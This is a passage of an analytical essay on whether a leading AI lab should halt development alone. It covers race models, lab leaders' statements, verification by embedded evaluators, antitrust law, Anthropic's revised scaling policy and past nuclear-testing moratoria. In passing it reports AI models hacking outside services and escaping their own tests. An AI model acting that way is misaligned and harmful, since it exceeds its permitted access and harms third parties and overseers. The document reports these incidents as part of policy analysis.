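| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column. The model has an exception when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win. If a halt removed one of three fiercely competing teams with no information about anyone's capability, the risk of disaster would fall from 67% to 50%, because the other two would compete less hard. But the model assumes that all teams follow the same rule for choosing precautions, so it leaves out the case in which the lab that halts is unusually careful.

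When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. It uses its whole lead for precautions, much as in the surgical pause, and would take no precautions if it had no lead.

In this model, ignorance of rivals' progress is always at least as safe as knowledge of it, which is a problem for proposals to let inspectors into labs. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result with a later model, in which rivals may compete less if they learn they are far apart but may cut corners if they learn they are close. Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be close in November 2026, so publishing exact measurements of their unreleased models could make both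 less careful.

### Models of a leader that slows down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its precautions only once, so none can respond to another's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the maximum speed. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

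The outcome depends on the size of that risk, compared with how much a firm's profit grows with its own capability (at rate *α*) and shrinks with its rival's (at rate *β*). Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, and lasting joint restraint is not.
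- Between this value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and joint restraint are equilibria, much as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would gain by slowing briefly even if its rival never did, because the period of safety is worth more than the lost lead.

In one example from the middle range, a leader with a small lead is exactly at the safety threshold. It slows to the speed of safety progress until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never slows, the slowdown is a mistake, because the leader gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

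In the cooperative strategy that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower races at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and only then slows down. A leader that halted would therefore be unable to tell whether its rival meant to cooperate or to overtake it until its lead was gone. The strategy also fails if capabilities are already far above what is safe, because the leader would lose too much while waiting for safety to catch up.

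Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about a lab that acts alone. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the baseline, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the risk is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The same limit on all three would reduce the risk to 6%. A lab acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common limit would.

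Whether rivals slow down depends on how much the prize for winning the race is worth. With three labs, if one holds back slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab has without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The other two are now more likely to win, so they gain a little more from each month's head start, but they also have more to lose in a catastrophe. The second effect is stronger when the prize is large.

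In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so labs can't reward restraint or punish cheating. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can do both immediately. Real labs are in between, since they can respond but may need weeks to notice a halt and change their plans. For a short halt by one lab, Gan's model is probably more realistic.

### Which game the labs are in

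The two payoff tables differ only in whether a lab prefers racing alone or a joint halt. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and a joint halt 3. If racing alone also added a probability *x* of a catastrophe worth 0, its expected value would be 4(1 − *x*), which is less than 3 when *x* is above 25%. A lab that believed the probability was that high would be in an assurance game.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. At exactly 10%, racing alone would still be worth 3.6 if extinction were no worse for a lab than halting alone. But if a lab's leaders rate extinction more than six points worse than halting alone, they would prefer a joint halt at that level of risk. Two labs that agree about the danger can therefore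 be in different games, because one counts only its own lost profits and the other also counts everyone's lives.

This makes the people who run the labs important. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports Altman saying that a 10% risk of catastrophe is not acceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma because racing is not in the racer's own interest. They say it increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race too, and has benefits that people may overestimate. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, the choice depends on four factors that also matter to companies: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology.

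In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices added to the risk for the player who made them, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The paper attributes these choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not to appetite for risk alone. This suggests that a leader that halts should encourage restraint in its followers, both by setting a cautious example and by giving them less reason to fear falling behind. But the participants risked only their own payoffs, whereas a rival's recklessness can ruin even a careful lab, which weakens that lab's reason to be careful alone.

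The labs are probably not all in the same game. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI talk as if they were in an assurance game, where each lab would prefer to stop if the others did. But investors, customers and some governments give them the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does better by continuing whatever the others do.

### What the lab leaders have said

Several leaders have said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. In June, Anthropic offered to join a coordinated halt. On 29 July, Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios.

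OpenAI went further. On September 6, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Siddiqui reports that he also urged voluntary pauses until the industry had shared safety benchmarks. When Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff that week, he said it was unclear whether the other labs would all agree. On September 11, Fortune's editor-in-chief asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk to make a plan. According to Oreskovic, Altman replied, "I think that will happen."

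Amodei published his call for pacing on the 12th. Altman agreed within a day, and Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). By the 15th, Altman was saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*).

Musk's three words expressed support for an idea but were not a promise by xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment signed the employees' statement in July, but an employee's signature does not commit the company. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese labs do not appear to have publicly offered to halt if others did. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the Chinese won't pause", but this was a prediction by an American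 official.

### What a promise is worth

A lab that promises to halt if others do gives up nothing until they halt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab wants its rivals to believe it will halt whether or not it will, so its promise is no evidence of what it will do. Promises are somewhat more useful in an assurance game, because a lab that convinces its rival to halt will then want to halt too. But even a lab that has already decided to race has a reason to make the same promise, because its payoff is 3 instead of 1 if its rival halts.

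The conditions are also hard to meet. Hassabis asked for every company and every country to take part, and Anthropic asked for all the developers near the frontier. A halt by one lab would meet neither condition. If every lab waits for all the others, none will ever stop, even if all of them are sincere. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued in June that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. This is a reasonable view of democracy, but it also gives each lab a reason to wait.

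On 29 September, less than three weeks after Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, their companies, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip company Nvidia. The accord commits them to internal safety controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development, as Gan points out.

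Other behaviour counts against the promises. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. No lab is known to have stopped in 2026 because a rival did, though labs had little opportunity to do so.

A more convincing promise would name the rivals, the work they must stop and the date by which the lab would stop too, and would let an outsider decide whether the rivals had met the terms. No leading lab has published such a promise. A lab that broke one would lose its reputation, and perhaps some of its staff.

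### Proof that a halt is real

Rivals can't match a halt they can't confirm, and an announcement alone leaves room for doubt because data centres look much the same from outside whether they are training a model or serving customers. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's version gives outside teams desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

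To confirm a halt in pretraining, evaluators would need to see the schedule of every large computing cluster the company uses, including rented ones, and check that no run had restarted under another name. A halt in internal use would be harder to confirm, because staff can use a model for research in thousands of small tasks. The evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their access, because rivals would not be reassured by findings they could not see.

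Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay before each firm can see what the other has developed. A firm that cheats during the delay gains a lead equal to the length of the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*. If safety progresses at half the maximum speed of development (*g* = 0.5) and cheating stays hidden for four months, the cheating firm gets two months ahead before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, joint restraint works only if the delay is below a certain limit. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay to days.

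Information makes races more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams use it only to decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to punish cheating. Evaluators could get most of the benefit and avoid some of the danger by reporting that a lab had stopped a training run, but not how capable its unreleased models were.

Evaluators at one lab can prove only that the lab itself has halted. If Anthropic halted, it would need similar evidence from OpenAI, Google and the other leading labs to know whether they had halted too.

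### Whether the law allows a joint stop

A lab may stop its own work at any time, but an agreement among competitors to stop together may violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause this way.

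Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead acknowledges that a court might see AI differently if the danger were catastrophic. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from customers and individual states.

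The antitrust risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four arrangements in *Coordinated Pausing*: each lab pauses voluntarily under public pressure, the labs sign an agreement, a shared auditor triggers pauses, or the law requires them. Felstead sees little risk in the voluntary version and a great deal in the signed agreement. The shared auditor is easier to defend, and a legal requirement would largely remove the risk. But the commitments, checks and penalties that would make labs trust a pause are also good evidence of an agreement.

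Even talking about a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The alleged harm fell on paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit may fail, since leaders who praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to anything. But it gives other executives a reason to say less, which makes it harder for rival companies to trust each other.

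The labs have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Their suspicion is understandable, because an agreement to slow research could protect the largest labs from competition. An exemption would be no easier to get in the EU, which abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and informally protects standards agreed between competitors only if they concern sustainability.

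Not everyone thinks an exemption is necessary. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether a joint slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Shared testing is much easier to defend than a shared decision to stop, however, so Miller's point supports joint study of the danger more than a joint halt.

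Until the law changes, American labs' safest joint response is a series of separate halts. One lab stops and lets evaluators publish the evidence, and the others then decide for themselves whether to follow. Each should be able to show that it had its own reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have shown this in the summer of 2026, because each had stopped after incidents involving its own models.

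## The argument that halting alone makes the world less safe

If one lab stops and its rivals carry on, the halt could do more harm than good, because a less careful developer might build the most dangerous models instead. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it withdrew a promise to pause.

### The promise of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards ready before a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, and to pause development and deployment if it did not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company called this a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards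 kept the risk acceptable.

The first version of the promise already let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also try to persuade the US government to act.

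Because this exception was in a footnote, many people believed that Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Even version 3.0 describes the earlier policy as applying "without regard to" other developers, despite the footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

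Anthropic never had to pause under the old rules. In May 2025 it switched on the safeguards for the first demanding level, which were meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The later levels looked far harder to meet. People at the company generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something else that would slow the company about as much. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause when keeping it was likely to cause that kind of delay.

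### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a list of safety goals, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

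An appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic will still delay. Two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
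|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until it reduces risk at least as well as they do |
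| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first commitment is close to a surgical pause because it lasts no longer than Anthropic's lead. The second would keep Anthropic from being the only careless lab. Neither applies if Anthropic's models are dangerous and its rivals are both close and careless, so the company may go ahead in the situation where a promise to halt alone would have mattered most. If its reasons depend heavily on the risks that other developers already create, it must publish a comparison with those developers and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

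Anthropic may have been in roughly this position by November 2026. By the AI Futures Project's calculation, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, not far from the doubling in the company's test. OpenAI was about level, so Anthropic had no clear lead, and it is unlikely to have had strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards. Its delay that month therefore seems to have gone beyond what the February text required. The company was free to do this, having clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

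Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, but they came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not have kept. They still think Anthropic could have made more unilateral promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

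### The case for carrying on

The policy's introduction treats this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

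Drawing on his time working on the old policy, Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He also felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models were below the danger thresholds, because concluding otherwise could have forced the company to stop. He does not think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

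Karnofsky is defending his own work at Anthropic, which benefits from being free to continue. Still, his point about pressure is good, and it applies to any promise to halt if a test comes out badly. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let outsiders judge the tests. In February, Karnofsky considered outside review too experimental, partly because few qualified reviewers were independent of the company. By the autumn, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which made outside review more realistic.

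His other main argument is that a lab may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. He calls this period the "grey zone". In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological weapons was low, but nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) gave the same example when it announced the new policy, and added that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Karnofsky expected a lab that paused in the grey zone to look "deluded and over-alarmist".

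OpenAI slowed down in such a zone in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack capabilities. This danger was easier for the public to believe because OpenAI's models had hacked several outside services only weeks earlier. OpenAI was also following its own framework, although Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. The slowdown lasted weeks, so he may still be right about a pause of years.

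He thinks a future unilateral pause could be the best way to sound the alarm, depending on the evidence and the politics, but he doubts that anyone could specify the right circumstances beforehand. That doubt is a stronger reason against a rigid promise to halt than against halting itself.

### Whose risk counts

When a catastrophe would harm everyone, it is hard to deny that the total risk from all developers matters more than the risk from one. But a halt by one lab can lower the total even if the others continue. Suppose three labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

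1 − 0.9³ = 27%

Suppose three labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. If one lab halts and the others behave as before, this falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. To cancel the improvement, the risk at each of the other two would have to rise to almost 15%.

Anthropic's argument is stronger if the first lab to build very powerful AI determines what happens to everyone. In that case, a rival's model would replace the halted lab's, and the total risk would depend on which is safer. The argument is also stronger if careful labs protect the world from careless ones. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, a halt might weaken the world's defences as well as remove a danger. In a short halt, defenders could keep using the lab's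 existing models, but those would become less useful as attackers got newer ones.

One problem with this argument is that every lab can make it, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would have changed little. Anthropic's reporting rules at least require it to make the argument openly and to admit when the overall risk is high. Williams and Freund doubt that this would have much effect. They expect less alarm if a lab reports that the risk is unacceptable but justifies going ahead than if it pauses.

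A lab might also refuse to build something dangerous because it would be responsible for the harm, whatever its rivals did. Karnofsky accepts that there could be reasons like this to pause, but the comparison of total risks leaves them out.

### When a safer model is worth a smaller lead

Anthropic's argument is strongest if the first lab to finish determines the outcome. In an example with invented numbers, the leader has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise a rival finishes first, and its AI would carry a 15% risk.

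total risk = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 15% = 11.5%

A halt reduces the leader's chance of finishing first to 50% but gives it time to lower its own risk to *r*. The halt makes the world safer if

0.5 × *r* + 0.5 × 15% < 11.5%, so *r* < 8%

The leader therefore has to remove more than a fifth of its own risk. The general rule is

required reduction = lost chance of finishing first × gap in risk ÷ remaining chance

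which here gives 0.2 × 5 ÷ 0.5 = 2 percentage points. Other numbers lead to very different answers:

| Rival's risk | Leader's chance of finishing first after the halt | Leader's risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 12% | 50% | 9.2% |
| 15% | 65% | 9.6% |
| 15% | 50% | 8.0% |
| 15% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 50% | No reduction is enough |

Whether the halt improves safety depends on how much more dangerous the rival is than the leader. If the rival is just as careful, losing the lead doesn't reduce safety, so any reduction in the leader's own risk makes the halt worthwhile. If the rival is three times as dangerous, the leader has to remove four fifths of its own risk to justify the same halt.

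The halt may also change the rival's risk. If the rival felt less pressure and its risk fell from 15% to 14%, the leader would break even at 9% instead of 8%. If the rival took more chances to get ahead and its risk rose to 17%, the leader would have to get its own risk below 6%.

A short, partial halt passes this test easily. If postponing pretraining for six weeks sets the leader back by only days, it might lower the leader's chance of finishing first from 70% to 69%. The reduction in the leader's risk needed to pass the test would then be less than a tenth of a percentage point, which a few security repairs might achieve. The pause of several years that Karnofsky feared would not pass so easily, because a leader that stopped for so long could lose almost all its chance of finishing first.

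### Whether the next lab is less careful

If Anthropic had stopped completely in late 2026, OpenAI would have been the lab most likely to take the lead. It is hard to show that OpenAI was much less careful. It had halted some of its own training in the summer and again in September, and it was using a good deal of computing power for monitoring. Its models had hacked outside companies, but Anthropic had had serious incidents too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The declaration does not mean that OpenAI was safer, but an outsider could hardly have said with confidence which lab was more dangerous, let alone that they were five percentage points apart.

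Meta might have been a more worrying replacement, since it had reported escapes in its own tests without announcing a halt. But a careless lab can set the pace only if it can catch up with the leaders. During a halt of a few weeks, probably only OpenAI or Google could do that. A halt of a year or more would give Meta, xAI and the best Chinese labs time to catch up, so the argument against halting is stronger for longer halts.

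A careful lab may also not stay careful. If the leader in the example keeps its 70% chance by cutting its safeguards to the rival's level, the total risk rises from 11.5% to 15%. Had it halted and learned nothing, the total would have been 12.5%. Staying ahead therefore helps only while the leader keeps its higher standards, and competition makes them hard to keep.

Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They are less worried than other critics because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Mowshowitz is harsher, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes the revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

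### Safety research at a halted lab

A halted developer would mostly keep its ability to do safety research for the first few months, contrary to Anthropic's claim that it would lose it. Its researchers would still have its existing models, and a halt can free other people to help them. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring before its November delay, and that they will stay there indefinitely. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now joining them.

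If Anthropic did only safety research, its money could also last for many years. It had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 26 October. The listing in November raised another $81 billion, according to Ortutay.

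Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, nearly four times those two sums combined. It will need a great deal of revenue to pay for that, which it is unlikely to earn with models that keep falling further behind. A long halt could therefore threaten the company's survival, unless it could cancel or resell much of the computing power.

The research would also suffer in a long halt. Karnofsky points out that some of the most important risks may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced. Researchers at a lab with old models could test rivals' public products, but they could not examine those models' weights or try different ways of training them. Anthropic's argument on this point is sound for a halt of a year or more but weak for one of six weeks.

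### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy for influencing other developers a "race to the top". One lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for recruits and customers then pushes others to adopt it. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason not to stop.

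The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is some of the best evidence for this idea. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first version. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed, and note that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

However, OpenAI had the strongest model in 2023, so one of the clearest successes of the race to the top came while Anthropic was behind. Amodei agrees that a lab does not have to lead for this approach to work. A lab that slipped from first place to second because of a halt would probably keep most of its influence. One that fell years behind would have more trouble keeping it, since fewer people would want to work there or buy its models.

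Writing a safety framework also required fairly little of other companies, so this success is weak evidence that they would imitate a halt, which would require much more. They might imitate a retreat more readily. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. But Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, and that some of them argued it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

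Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives these critics some support. He thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thinks Anthropic played down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic is trying to set an example of caution while depending on the development that most worries the people it wants to reassure.

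How much the leader speeds up the others is uncertain. Direct spillover between close rivals seems small, but a strong new model also pressures them to hurry. If that pressure is large, a halt gives every lab more time, and the comparison of total risks above makes halting look worse than it is.

A halt could also change a lab's influence on governments. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, and that a lab would be less persuasive after stopping because it would no longer seem likely to win. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. These views are compatible if the lab halts briefly while it is ahead, because it would be giving up something valuable and its call for rules would be hard to dismiss as the complaint of a loser.

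Williams and Freund also argue that, by Anthropic's own reasoning that no company can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation than it was doing in early 2026. Amodei's two essays that autumn partly did this by proposing legislation.

### What investors, customers and staff might do

Karnofsky predicted that a unilateral pause would probably help rivals raise money and recruit. Investors gave little sign of this in November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and the price later fell as low as $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). When the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei had announced the delay, the shares rose by about 7%. They finished the day up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish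 Higher*, 2026). On 3 December they reached $118.86, which valued the company at $1.57 trillion (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, 2026).

This does not show that investors like halts. The shares had risen 10.98% on the Friday before the announcement, so large daily gains were not unusual for a company in its second week on the market. Rumours had also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts were sceptical, but investors may have taken them as a sign that its models were strong. Some may have taken the delay itself as a similar sign, or hoped that the laws Amodei was asking for would protect the largest labs.

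The rise better supports the narrower conclusion that investors generally did not expect a six-week delay to lose Anthropic its place at the frontier. Those who did would probably have sold, and there were too few of them to hold the price down. The others may have agreed with the forecasters who expected the delay to set Anthropic back by only days.

Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. It disclosed that it had already delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, possibly as part of its summer pause (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). Investors still bought $81 billion of shares. They would also struggle to end a halt they disliked because, as Mowshowitz reads the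 prospectus, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

Customers take longer to react to a halt in training because they keep using models the lab has already released. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when it had its summer pause. But that pause affected only unreleased models, so it is unlikely to have driven many customers away that soon. If the November delay reduces Anthropic's sales, the effect should appear in 2027, when rivals may have new models and Anthropic's is late. Its pause in general releases could hurt it sooner.

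Anthropic can lose staff by continuing as well as by halting. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company over its approach to safety and spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. More than 100 people attended, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A halt might have kept some employees like Coxon but lost others who joined to build the most capable models, and Anthropic would need those people when it resumed. If many of them left for OpenAI or Google, that would be the first good evidence for Karnofsky's prediction about recruiting.

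## Earlier unilateral halts in nuclear testing, biological weapons and genetics

No AI halt has yet lasted long enough for rivals to consider how to respond. But governments and scientists have unilaterally stopped dangerous work before, and their rivals had months or years to decide what to do. Some rivals also stopped within weeks. Others continued, including the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons.

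### The Soviet halt of 1958 and the moratorium that followed

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), and people around the world had begun to fear the radioactive fallout. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It would consider itself free to start again if the other nuclear powers refused to stop, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *End of Nuclear Tests*.

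The Soviet Union at first gave up little by halting its tests, because it had just finished an intense series and the United States was about to begin one. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the promise to stop testing came "in bold headlines" and the exception "in small type". The American tests went ahead, but in the same letter Eisenhower suggested that experts from both sides begin studying how to check compliance with a ban.

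The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would extend the halt year by year if inspections were working and other disarmament talks progressed (Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). All three powers hurried to test in September and October, so the original Soviet halt lasted only about six months.

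The joint moratorium nearly failed in its first week. The Soviet Union kept testing for several days after negotiations opened on 31 October. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. There would have been no moratorium if Eisenhower had answered each Soviet test with one of his own.

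No agreement on inspections followed. Eisenhower let the American commitment expire at the end of 1959. He promised only to give notice before any test, and said weapons research would continue in the laboratory (Eisenhower, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). But none of the three powers tested for another 20 months. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In the United States, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York argued that the country could not risk falling behind (Time, *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*). By 1961 the military chiefs were urging a return to testing, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

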